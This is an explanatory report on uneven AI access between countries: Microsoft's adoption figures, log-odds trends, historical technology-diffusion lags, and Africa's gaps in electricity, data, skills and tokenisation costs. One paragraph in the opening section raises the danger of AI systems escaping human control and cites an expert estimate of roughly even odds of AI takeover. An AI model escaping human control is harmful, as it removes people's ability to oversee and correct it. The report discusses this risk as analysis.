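# Unequal access to advanced technology between countries, and whether narrowing the gap matters for the transition to AGI

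## What is uneven, and in what ways could it matter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that ordinarily take human thought, such as reading an X-ray, translating a letter or writing a computer program. A small number of companies in a few economies build the most capable systems. People in rich countries use them far more than people in poor countries do, and sub-Saharan Africa is among the regions furthest behind. Steam engines, electricity and the internet also reached poor countries late. AI differs in that some of the leading companies are trying to build machines that match people at nearly all intellectual work, which would change economies and the balance of power everywhere, including in countries that had no part in building them. Policies that narrow the gap might alter how that change goes, or they might have almost no effect on it but still do a great deal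 of good in the places they reach.

### From narrow AI to superintelligence

Until a few years ago, every AI system was narrow, meaning it could do one task or a small range of tasks, such as recognising images or transcribing speech. Large language models, which learn patterns from enormous quantities of text, can do many. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls such systems general-purpose AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, at least as well as they do it. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) defines it slightly more strictly, as AI that can perform all the cognitive tasks humans can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

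The wording of the definition above matters because OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, presented its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as the beginning of the "AGI era" (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model*, 2026). That looks premature under the definition, because choosing what to research is intellectual work, and *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no disclosed AI system that sets its own research agenda. The words "nearly all" in the definition do leave some room for argument. The transition to AGI is the period from today's AI until AGI exists and its first large effects on economies and power have played out.

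Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, so a model can leave the frontier without changing if rivals overtake it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from the places that have it to those that do not. It is measured by the adoption lag, or the number of years between an invention and its first use in a country, and by the intensity of use, or how much the country uses the technology once it arrives. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity about 40 and the internet about 20. ChatGPT drew half its traffic from middle-income countries within six months, but those are not the poorest countries, and early use does not guarantee heavy use later.

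American laboratories build the most advanced AI models in late 2026, and Chinese companies are their main challengers. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Qwen4-Max from China's Alibaba, all released between 9 and 18 November. The American laboratories are also giving AI a growing share of their AI research. The fullest outside assessment of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, an AI safety research organisation, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points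 out that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI estimates in the November edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026) that AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step work) at the company completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. People still direct the research at both companies.

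### Who builds, who uses, who gains

The "AI divide" between countries usually refers to three separate gaps, and a country that is ahead on one can be behind on another.

The gap is starkest in building AI systems. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch takes data, specialist staff and compute (the processing power, from chips and data centres, that trains and runs AI models). Bengio and colleagues put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, which few companies can afford. Even most rich countries build no such systems, so the gap is not simply between rich and poor countries.

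Access is more a matter of degree. In some countries over half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. Some people have no electricity or internet connection. For others the obstacle is price. TecAdmin lists output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at $40 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and output from Qwen4-Max at $4.50, and a bill in dollars is harder to pay for a firm with low revenues. General-purpose models also perform worse in languages that are scarce in their training data. A few models require the maker's permission. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber, which finds security flaws in software, to customers it has approved, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and adapt, don't require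 permission, but users still have to find the compute to run them.

A country's gains from AI depend on more than how much it uses the technology. The World Bank stresses that AI also needs reliable infrastructure, good schools, strong institutions and data in local languages to be useful, and expects it to raise productivity only slowly where these are missing. Gains can also fail to reach most people within a country. In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) argue that as AI comes to guide decisions about credit, insurance and procurement, it will favour people whose identity and transactions a machine can check from digital records. Street traders and small farmers without such records would lose access to loans and contracts even if no machine took over their work, while well-connected elites in the same country would carry on much as before. A country's AI use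 could therefore rise while many of its people ended up with less, though the argument is conceptual and the paper does not test it.

Kenya illustrates the differences. None of the companies behind the November models is Kenyan. Yet a student in Nairobi with a phone and a data bundle can ask a model from San Francisco a question, and AI use could become common across the country without any Kenyan laboratory training a frontier model. It is harder to say what Kenya would gain. If a Kenyan clinic pays an American company for an AI service, the clinic gains whatever the service is worth to it beyond the fee, and the fee goes abroad. A Kenyan firm that does clerical work for foreign clients could lose its contracts once the clients automate that work, even if nobody in Kenya used AI.

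So the gaps influence one another, but only loosely. Kenya's dependence on foreign builders is a risk because a supplier can raise its price, withdraw a product or ignore Swahili. The World Bank recognises this risk but also sees an advantage in concentration, because other countries can customise the models that a few companies have spent billions building, without repeating the expense.

### Four ways to matter for the transition

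A policy that narrows one of these gaps could change when AGI arrives, how safe the transition is, who controls AGI, or who gains from it.

When AGI arrives depends on what goes into AI research. Korinek estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models grew about fourfold a year and that algorithms became about 2.5 times more efficient a year, which together raise effective compute roughly tenfold a year. AI's own research work is another input. The *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes a possible feedback loop in which more capable AI can do more research, and that research can produce more capable AI. Nearly all of this happens inside a handful of laboratories. A policy aimed at poor countries would therefore change when AGI arrives only if it changed the money, chips, talent or data available to those laboratories,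 or how fast their owners and governments chose to go.

The two main safety dangers are that people might use powerful AI to do serious harm and that AI systems might escape human control. Safety is linked to timing because faster AI research could outrun the work of measuring what new systems can do and testing safeguards for them, as the AI Security Institute warns. The size of the danger is a matter of judgement. Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the standard methods for training language models and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He made the case in lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). This is one expert's estimate, and nobody can check it against a record of past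 cases. But if he is even roughly right, a policy with a small effect on safety could matter more than one with a large effect on almost anything else.

Control is the power to decide how fast developers go, what rules bind them and what they may use AI for. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that AGI "must be democratically governed" and that people everywhere need a meaningful voice in how frontier AI develops. Existing channels provide little such voice. Kenya, for instance, is among the more than 30 countries and organisations that nominated members of the panel advising on Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report*. The panel gives only technical feedback and the report makes no specific policy recommendations, so a Kenyan expert on the panel can correct the science but cannot delay a model.

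In Korinek's simple model, labour is the scarce input in today's economy, and wages have risen with output because production cannot expand without workers. After AGI, and assuming that robotics catches up, machines could replace workers at every task, and companies could build more machines as needed. Output would grow faster, but labour would no longer be the scarce input. Income would then depend much more on owning machines, or on having a claim against those who own them, which would be a problem for a country whose people mostly live on wages. Lechuga López and Lara sketch three futures for the Global South, their term for regions at a structural disadvantage in the world economy. Cheap expertise might make location irrelevant, rich countries might stop needing poor countries' workers and markets, or present inequality might sharpen. They think the third is the most plausible, though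 they base this ranking on argument rather than a forecast.

### Good for poor countries, or a change in the transition?

A policy can matter a lot for one of these four and not at all for the others. For example, a service that texts weather forecasts to farmers with basic phones, the kind of cheap tool that the World Bank calls small AI, raises farmers' incomes by improving their planting decisions, but it doesn't affect how soon a laboratory in California finishes its next model. Giving Kenya a vote in an international body that can halt a dangerous training run would shift control, and perhaps affect safety, without raising anyone's income.

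Other policies would improve access but might make AI less safe. If a company released a near-frontier model as open weights, researchers and firms in poor countries would get cheap access to it. Bengio and colleagues accept that such models have large benefits for people with few resources, but point out that developers cannot recall them and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. Benefit sharing refers to deliberate efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social benefits. One form of it, a fund that paid poor countries a share of AI companies' profits, would change who gains even if nobody in those countries used a chatbot.

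The claim that narrowing the gap would be good for poor countries is different from the claim that it would change how the transition to AGI goes. The first is about welfare, and the evidence for it is familiar, such as whether a tool works, whether people can use it, and whether the money would have done more good if spent on vaccines or roads. Supporting the second requires tracing a policy's effects through to the decisions of a few laboratories and governments, or to how the proceeds of AGI are divided, and showing that the effects there are large enough to notice.

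Evidence that narrowing the gap improves people's lives gives little support to the claim that it matters for the transition to AGI. According to the World Bank, the gains that AI has already brought to public services in developing countries come largely from predictive algorithms, such as those used in weather forecasting. Those gains would remain even if AGI were never built. A programme that catches disease early is worth having even if it has no effect on when AGI arrives, so a policy that doesn't change the transition may still deserve funding.

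The two claims are closest on who gains, because the transition includes AGI's first large economic effects. Even there, one can be true without the other. Extra income in 2027 would benefit Kenya, but it would affect the country's share of AGI's proceeds only if it led to something that is still valuable when AGI arrives. What that would be is disputed. Lechuga López and Lara think exclusion reinforces itself, because people whom lenders and buyers turn away produce fewer of the records that would let them back in. If they are right, an early start is worth a good deal. Korinek's reasoning is an argument against one popular kind of early start, paying to teach people skills, because cognitive skills would lose much of their market value if machines came to do all cognitive work. Power stations and data centres would presumably keep their value, because the machines need them too.

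## How large are the gaps between countries, and are they widening?

Microsoft regularly estimates AI use in 147 economies, measured as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (a tool such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code) during a half-year or quarter. *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put the share for the second half of 2025 at 24.7% in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the shares for the first quarter of 2026 at 27.5% and 15.4%. Microsoft's estimates for the second quarter were 28.8% and 16.2%, according to Infobae (2026). The last two columns of the table below are calculated from these percentages.

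| Period | North | South | Gap in points | Ratio | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 | 0.68 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 | 0.69 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 | 0.73 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 | 0.74 |

The gap in percentage points has grown in every period measured, but most of the world's AI users live in the Global South. The world average in the second quarter, 18.8%, was much closer to the South's rate than to the North's, which implies that the South has about four-fifths of the working-age population and roughly two-thirds of users. The South also gained more than twice as many new users as the North that quarter, even though its usage rate fell further behind.

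The two groups overlap a good deal. Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* calls the labels misleading because the "North" includes the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which have the highest rates of all. Costa Rica, at 29.7% in the second quarter according to Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica*, is above the North's average, and Colombia, at 25.9%, is not far below it. South Africa reached 23.1% in the first quarter and ranked 46th, two places above Japan, according to IT-Online's *SA holds its own as global AI adoption accelerates* (2026). But use in much of Africa is probably below 10%, so neither South Africa's rate nor the average for the whole South is a good guide to the countries at the bottom.

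### How Microsoft arrives at its figures

Microsoft cannot observe everyone who uses AI, so it estimates each country's usage from telemetry, the automatic activity records that software sends back to its maker. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that these records come from over a billion Windows devices. Microsoft removes users' identities and calculates the fraction of its users in a country who visited an AI tool. According to MBI Deep Dives' *AI diffusion*, it then multiplies that fraction by the share of the population with a desktop device and by a factor for mobile use that varies by country.

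If 30% of Microsoft's users in a hypothetical country used an AI tool and 20% of the population had a desktop device, the first two terms would give 6%. A mobile factor of 2 would raise the estimate to 12%, and a factor of 3 to 18%. The mobile factor matters less in rich countries, where most people have computers, but in poor countries it can account for most of the estimate. The people Microsoft does observe in poor countries are the minority with a computer, who are probably richer and better educated than their neighbours. The estimate could be too high, because phone users may be less interested in AI than computer owners are, or too low, because they may use it through apps that Microsoft doesn't track.

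The method also makes it hard to use these data to explain the gap. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the series, reports a strong correlation between a country's AI use and its GDP. Much of that correlation is surely real. But rich countries have more devices and better internet access, and the formula multiplies by device access, so some of it would appear even if computer owners everywhere used AI at the same rate. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Microsoft's telemetry alone may bias the results.

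The estimates also only partly capture use on Apple devices, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). Microsoft assigns a regional average to countries with too little data for their own estimate, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains, so two poor neighbours may look similar only because they were given the same average. Forsal.pl reports that a single visit to any of 19 tracked tools counts as use. The series therefore measures how many people have used AI recently but gives almost no information about how intensively they use it, since a student who tried a chatbot once counts the same as a programmer who works with one all day.

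The limited coverage of Microsoft's data matters most for China. Microsoft put Chinese use at 16.4% in the first quarter of 2026, about half the American rate, although China has several of the world's leading AI companies. Official Chinese statistics had put it much higher, according to Forsal.pl. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* reported that Microsoft acknowledges its measure does not yet include some new AI services. Microsoft plans to widen the measure in its next edition and expects this to raise China's rate especially.

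This could change the headline gap substantially. China has about 1.4 billion people, so if Microsoft counts it in the Global South, it makes up roughly a fifth of that group. Every ten points of undercounting in China would then lower the South's average by about two points. If the true Chinese rate were 30%, the gap in the second quarter would be closer to 10 points than 12.6. A constant undercount would lower the South's figure in every period without affecting how much the gap widened, but the trend would be distorted if Chinese users were moving to services that Microsoft doesn't track. In either case, the gap might narrow suddenly in the next edition only because Microsoft had started counting more tools.

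### Whether "widening" is the right word

Which countries are pulling ahead depends on whether one measures growth in percentage points or proportionally. In the second half of 2025, the ten countries with the largest percentage-point gains in use were all high-income economies, led by South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft also ranked countries by proportional growth in use between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. South Korea still came first, but the top fifteen also included Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam and Cambodia, where use grew by about 25% or more, though it included no African countries.

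Whether the gap between North and South is widening also depends on the measure. Between the second half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the gap widened from 10.6 to 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, but the ratio of the two rates barely changed, going from 1.75 to 1.79 to 1.78. In the second quarter of 2026, use grew slightly faster in the South in proportional terms (5.2% against 4.7%), although the gap in percentage points still rose.

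Neither measure is well suited to a technology that is still spreading. Adoption usually follows an S-curve, growing slowly while few people have the technology, quickly in the middle, and slowly again once most people have it. Suppose two regions follow the same curve, with one a few years behind the other. The gap in percentage points is tiny at first because almost nobody in either region has the technology. It then widens for years as the leader enters the steep part of the curve, and narrows as the leader levels off and the follower catches up, even though the follower's delay stays the same.

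Log-odds deal with this problem. If a share p of people use AI, the odds of use are p/(1−p), or the number of users for each non-user, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1−p))

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve, p = 1/(1+e^−(a+kt)), where t is time, k is the speed of adoption and a sets the starting point. By the formula above, its log-odds are a + kt, which is a straight line. Two regions with the same speed but different starting dates therefore follow parallel lines. The vertical distance between the lines is the speed multiplied by the delay in years, so it stays constant as long as the delay does. If the distance grows, the follower is adopting more slowly than the leader, and the shape of the curve cannot explain the difference.

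In the second half of 2025, the odds of using AI were 0.247/0.753, or 0.328, in the North and 0.141/0.859, or 0.164, in the South. The North's odds were therefore twice as high. The logarithms of the odds were −1.11 and −1.81, a difference of 0.69. This difference rose to 0.73 in the first quarter of 2026 and 0.74 in the second, when the North's odds were 2.09 times as high as the South's.

It helps to see what the other measures would do if the difference in log-odds stayed at 0.74 from the first adopters to the last:

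| North | South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 1.0 | 2.07 |
| 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |
| 59% | 41% | 18 | 1.45 |
| 90% | 81% | 9 | 1.11 |

In this example, the two regions adopt AI at the same speed, yet the gap in points grows until the North reaches about 59%, while the ratio of their adoption rates moves steadily closer to 1. Some of the widening in Microsoft's headline figure was therefore to be expected, and the gap is likely to widen further even if the South keeps pace.

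There has also been some real divergence. The difference in log-odds has risen from 0.68 to 0.74 since the first half of 2025, and the South's log-odds have risen about a fifth more slowly than the North's. Most of the increase came between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The increase in the second quarter could be due to rounding alone, because Microsoft reports percentages to one decimal place. Four observations, all with the measurement problems above, are weak evidence of a trend. The South appears to be falling behind slowly, and much more slowly than the gap in percentage points suggests.

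The logistic curve above also assumes that adoption in both regions will level off at 100%, but people without internet access cannot use a chatbot. Microsoft puts internet access at 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South. In the first quarter, the South's 15.4% adoption rate was equivalent to about 23% of its internet users, and the North's 27.5% to about 31%. If the South had had the North's internet access, that quarter's gap would have been about half as large. This optimistically assumes that newly connected people would use AI as much as those already online. If access stalls, the South's curve will flatten early and the difference in log-odds will grow quickly.

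If the South's log-odds of usage keep rising as fast as they did over the past year, its usage will reach the North's present 28.8% in about three years, around the middle of 2029. If its usage instead keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will take about four years. The North's usage will also have risen by then. Both delays are short compared with the roughly 20 years the internet took just to reach lower-income countries, but whether they are short compared with the transition to AGI depends on when AGI arrives.

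### What people use AI for, and who builds it

People in the two groups also use AI for different things, according to Blu Radio's report on a Microsoft comparison of conversations with Copilot, its chatbot. In economies like Colombia's, requests for help with schoolwork were 32.3% more common than the world average, and requests for help learning a new skill were 29.2% more common. Creating images, writing and programming also made up a larger share of use there. People in the North asked relatively more often for information, advice and help with shopping. Microsoft attributes the difference partly to the South's younger population. Copilot users may not resemble users of other chatbots, but the finding is evidence that AI use in poorer countries is not mostly idle experimentation.

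Microsoft cautions that a high rate of use does not necessarily mean that firms are more productive or that the economy is growing faster, according to Világgazdaság's *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026). A country can also use AI widely without helping to build it. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) introduced separate indices for frontier models, infrastructure and use, and countries rank very differently on them. The United States leads in frontier models and infrastructure but ranked only 21st in use in the second quarter of 2026, at about 33%, just behind Hungary. The United Arab Emirates leads the world in use, but the companies behind the flagship models of November 2026 are all American or Chinese.

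### Access to agents

Counting users is a less useful way to measure access to AI agents, because one person can run many at once. It worked better when nearly everyone used AI by typing questions into a chatbot. Sharp and colleagues (2025) separate access to agents into three aspects: availability (whether a person or organisation can use an agent at all), quality (how capable the agent is) and quantity (how many agents the user can run).

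Microsoft's measure is closest to availability. A person without electricity lacks availability, and so does a security firm that OpenAI has not approved to use GPT-6 Cyber. Quality matters more as agents take on longer jobs, because an early mistake may spoil all the work that follows. It matters most when agents compete with each other. If a Kenyan exporter's agent negotiates a price with a European supermarket chain's agent, the exporter may lose money because the other agent is better, even though both companies count as AI users.

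Quantity depends on money and compute, and it could be the most unequal of the three. Suppose a market-research job takes an agent five million tokens of output. At November prices, the job would cost $200 on Claude Fable 5.2 ($40 per million tokens) and $22.50 on Qwen4-Max ($4.50 per million). A bank in New York could easily afford $20,000 a day to run a hundred such jobs on Claude Fable 5.2, while a small firm in Nairobi might hesitate to pay for one. A survey that asked only whether each used AI agents would miss this difference.

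Chatbot use can also only partly make up for this. A hundred people who each ask a chatbot an occasional question still do most of their work themselves, while one company with a hundred agents may be adding something closer to a hundred workers. A country could therefore catch up on Microsoft's measure while falling further behind in how much work AI does for it.

### What narrows the gap without any policy

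Several forces tend to narrow the gaps even if governments and donors do nothing. A given level of capability gets cheaper over time because researchers find ways to achieve it with less computation. Korinek estimates that algorithms became about 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, training a model to the same capability takes about a sixteenth as much compute after three years. Users' prices also depend on chips, electricity and profit margins, so they may fall at a different rate. Still, a model that only a large company can afford at its release may be affordable for a small clinic a few years later.

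Open-weight models speed this up, because many companies can host the same model and competition between them pushes its price towards the cost of running it. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by a few months. If that holds, a firm in Nairobi can use a model nearly as good as the best one from a few months earlier.

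The clearest evidence that price and openness affect who uses AI comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its model as open weights and made its chatbot free. Misra and colleagues detected a sharp increase in AI use after DeepSeek's launch in early 2025, and Microsoft estimates that people in Africa use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions do. DeepSeek's market share is highest in China, Belarus, Cuba and Russia, but this is weak evidence about price because American services face restrictions in several of these markets. Its use in Africa is better evidence, although promotion by Huawei and other Chinese companies may also have raised use there. Microsoft also competes with DeepSeek and has reasons to draw attention to a Chinese rival's success.

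Models are also getting better at languages other than English. On South Korea's university entrance exam, the model behind ChatGPT's free version once scored 16, while GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Korean use of AI rose from 25.9% to 40.6% between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft treats this as encouraging for speakers of languages that are scarce in training data, but it is weak evidence for them. Korean is not scarce in training data, and companies have a stronger commercial reason to improve their models' Korean than their Yoruba. The government's promotion of AI and a craze for AI-generated cartoons, which brought in many first-time users, may also have contributed to the rise in use.

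These forces were all at work in 2025 and 2026. They may have slowed the gap's growth, but it still grew a little on every measure in the first table. They also improve availability more than the other aspects of access, because by the time a model's capability becomes cheap, newer models are more capable. By OpenAI's estimate, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed unaided doubled between March and October 2026. If the agents that firms can buy improved at the same rate, a firm that got them seven months late would have an agent that completed half as many of those tasks. The delay would hardly matter for translating a letter, which older models do well enough, but it could matter a great deal to a Kenyan bank whose attackers had the newer agent.

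## Why does new technology reach sub-Saharan Africa late?

Economists have traced how dozens of technologies, from spinning machines to the internet, spread between countries over the past two centuries. A country can fall behind because a technology arrives late, or because people use it sparingly for decades after it arrives. New technologies now arrive sooner almost everywhere, including in Africa, but sparing use has persisted. In the twentieth century, sparing use probably did more than late arrival to widen the income gap between rich and poor countries.

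### Late arrival and light use

Few poor countries recorded when their first telephone or tractor arrived, so economists have to infer the date. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, inferred it from the shape of curves showing how each technology spread. The logarithm of a country's telephone lines relative to its income climbs steeply over time at first, then flattens towards a straight line. This curve has much the same shape across countries, but if one country got telephones 30 years after another, its curve sits 30 years further to the right. The curve bends most just after a technology arrives, so the bend helps to date the arrival even where the earliest records are missing. Across 15 technologies and 166 countries, Comin and Hobijn found an average adoption lag of 45 years, with shorter lags for newer technologies.

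Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, also measured how high each curve sits. Two countries might get telephones in the same year, yet one might still have far fewer of them decades later, even allowing for its income. That lasting shortfall is a difference in intensity of use. They estimated both quantities for 25 technologies in 139 countries, including these six (the last column converts their logarithms into percentages):

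| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag | Average intensity, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

The trends across all 25 technologies imply that non-Western countries got a technology invented in 1820 about 42 years later than Western ones and used it 55% as intensively. For a technology invented in 1983, the trends imply that non-Western countries got it only about three years later but used it only about 24% as intensively.

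In Comin and Mestieri's model, these two gaps affect income very differently. If a poor country gets every technology D years later than a rich one and uses each at a fraction I of the rich country's intensity, then in the long run

rich income ÷ poor income = e^(gD) × (1/I)^(1/0.7)

where g is the yearly growth rate of income in the leading countries and 0.7 is labour's share of income. With growth of 2% a year, a three-year delay makes the rich country only about 6% richer. An intensity of 24% makes it more than seven times richer. A delay costs the poor country only the growth it missed while waiting, whereas light use lowers its income for as long as it lasts.

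The average Western income was 1.9 times the non-Western average in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri fed their estimated trends into the model, it reproduced about three-quarters of that widening. Adoption lags accounted for about half of the divergence in the nineteenth century. But if intensity of use had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820. These results come from a simulation, and low income also reduces technology use, since poor people buy fewer machines. Comin and Mestieri adjust for income's effect on demand, but they don't try to explain why intensity diverged.

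Africa has done worse than other poor regions on both measures. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo), written for the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, extended the estimates to 31 technologies. It found that Africa adopts most technologies 10 to more than 50 years after the global average and has the widest gaps in intensity. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) showed that countries rank similarly from one technology to the next, so part of the reason must be common to many technologies. Poor roads and schools, scarce credit and weak institutions are obvious candidates.

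### Is ChatGPT an exception?

The World Bank's 2026 *World Development Report*, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, gives lags of about 80 years for steam engines, 40 for electricity and 20 for the internet, compared with six months for ChatGPT. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, over 70% of its traffic came from the United States, but middle-income countries later accounted for half.

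AI has spread remarkably fast, but the comparison exaggerates its lead over earlier technologies. The historical figures count the years until lower-income countries had widely adopted a technology. That is why the World Bank's lag for the internet is 20 years, while Comin and Mestieri's, which is based on when the internet arrived, is six. The ChatGPT figure counts visits from the first months, and it covers middle-income countries, which include Brazil and China as well as Kenya. Low- and middle-income countries together have 6.8 billion people, so even half the traffic would be less than their share of the world's population, which is over four-fifths.

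Sub-Saharan Africa contributed little to the surge. Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam led the middle-income countries in mid-2025, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). Low-income countries, most of which are African, produced less than 1% of generative AI traffic by March 2024, according to eTrade for all's *Who on earth is using generative AI?*

Use per person is a better comparison. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports from UN figures that only 27% of people in low-income countries are online. Together, these figures imply that about one person in 500 in the poorest countries was using ChatGPT.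 The World Bank's data page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* puts visits per internet user in high-income countries at nearly 50 times the low-income level in May 2025. Web traffic data miss some AI use, but they would have to miss almost all of it in poor countries to explain a gap that large.

The evidence on whether poor countries are catching up is mixed. A World Bank blog post reports that ChatGPT adoption has grown relatively faster in low- and middle-income countries. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025) found that GDP per person strongly predicts growth in adoption, which suggests richer countries are pulling away. These findings may be compatible, because fast proportional growth from a tiny base adds few users.

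ChatGPT also spread quickly because it needed less new infrastructure. A steam engine needed coal, mechanics and a factory, while a chatbot is available to anyone who already has a phone, electricity and an internet connection. Those took decades to arrive, and ChatGPT's six-month lag came on top of that. The adoption lag has almost disappeared for people who have all three, but others are still waiting for these older technologies.

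### What is missing

Almost 600 million Africans, about four in ten, had no electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Global Voices (2026). Even those with a connection cannot always rely on it, and power cuts are a daily problem for businesses and hospitals in South Africa and Côte d'Ivoire. An unreliable supply does more harm to a firm that needs computers, routers and servers to run all day than to someone who occasionally asks a chatbot a question, since a phone can be charged when the power returns.

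Internet access is scarcer still, at 37% in Africa against 67% worldwide, according to Okolo and Raji. This is partly because some areas lack phone masts, but coverage is growing. Sub-Saharan Africa accounted for 75% of the world's expansion in mobile internet coverage in 2024, according to Global Voices. People within range of a signal may still be unable to afford to use it.

Global Voices puts the price of a gigabyte of mobile data at between 2% and 10% of average monthly income in many countries of the region, although it gives no source. Even the top of that range would not rule out typing questions to an AI, because a 500-word answer is only a few kilobytes and a gigabyte should cover thousands of exchanges. The price matters much more for voice, which people who read poorly need more than others do, and for images, video and agents that move large files.

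Devices are another obstacle. Most AI services are designed for smartphones, but many more adults in poor countries own a basic mobile phone than a smartphone. Price seems to matter a good deal. The World Bank cites an estimate that handset purchases in Kenya rose by 200% after the government removed a 16% tax on them in 2009. The tax cut's effect was probably smaller, because phones were spreading quickly anyway and the estimate comes partly from the mobile industry's trade body, which has an interest in lower taxes.

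Skills will take longer to change than prices. In sub-Saharan Africa, 89% of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text, according to the World Bank. Many rural schools are poorly equipped to introduce children to AI, since 32% lack regular electricity and 68% lack a consistent internet connection. Laboratories in rich countries can also outbid African universities and companies for researchers.

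Finally, sub-Saharan Africa is short of compute and capital. The United States and China have 86% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025). This matters more to a developer who wants to train a model on local data, or a hospital that cannot send its records abroad, than to people who only want to use a chatbot. The largest American technology companies expect to spend over $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, while South Africa's GDP is about $427 billion. No African government can match that spending, but a clinic that wants to use AI doesn't need it to, and is more likely to have trouble paying for a few laptops and a backup battery.

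These obstacles overlap, so removing one may achieve little. A free smartphone is not much use to someone who cannot charge it, afford data or read the answer. The World Bank reports that people use chatbots more intensively in countries with better electricity and internet, higher literacy and stronger institutions, even after adjusting for GDP per person. The adjustment makes it less likely that these factors are just signs of wealth, though it can't show how much each contributes.

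### Why language can raise the price

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. English makes up a large share of that writing, and most African languages make up a tiny share. An English word therefore appears in thousands of contexts, but a word of Chichewa, which is widely spoken in Malawi, may appear only a handful of times. As a result, the model learns Chichewa grammar less reliably and misses more of what a Chichewa speaker means. It can carry over some facts it learned in English, but not customs or local knowledge that nobody has written down in either language.

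Scarce text also affects how the model divides up words. Before training, developers usually run a program that finds frequent letter sequences in a sample of text and makes each one a token. Common English words typically become single tokens, while a word from a language that is rare in the sample is split into several, so the same sentence often takes more tokens in that language than in English.

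Developers who build on these models usually pay by the token. Suppose a sentence takes 10 tokens in English and 25 in Chichewa (the real ratio depends on the model and the language). Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so a million such sentences would cost $400 in English and $1,000 in Chichewa. The Chichewa would also take longer to produce, because the model writes one token at a time, and it would probably be worse. People who use a free chatbot don't see this cost, but a Malawian start-up that offers a service in Chichewa has to absorb it or pass it on to its customers.

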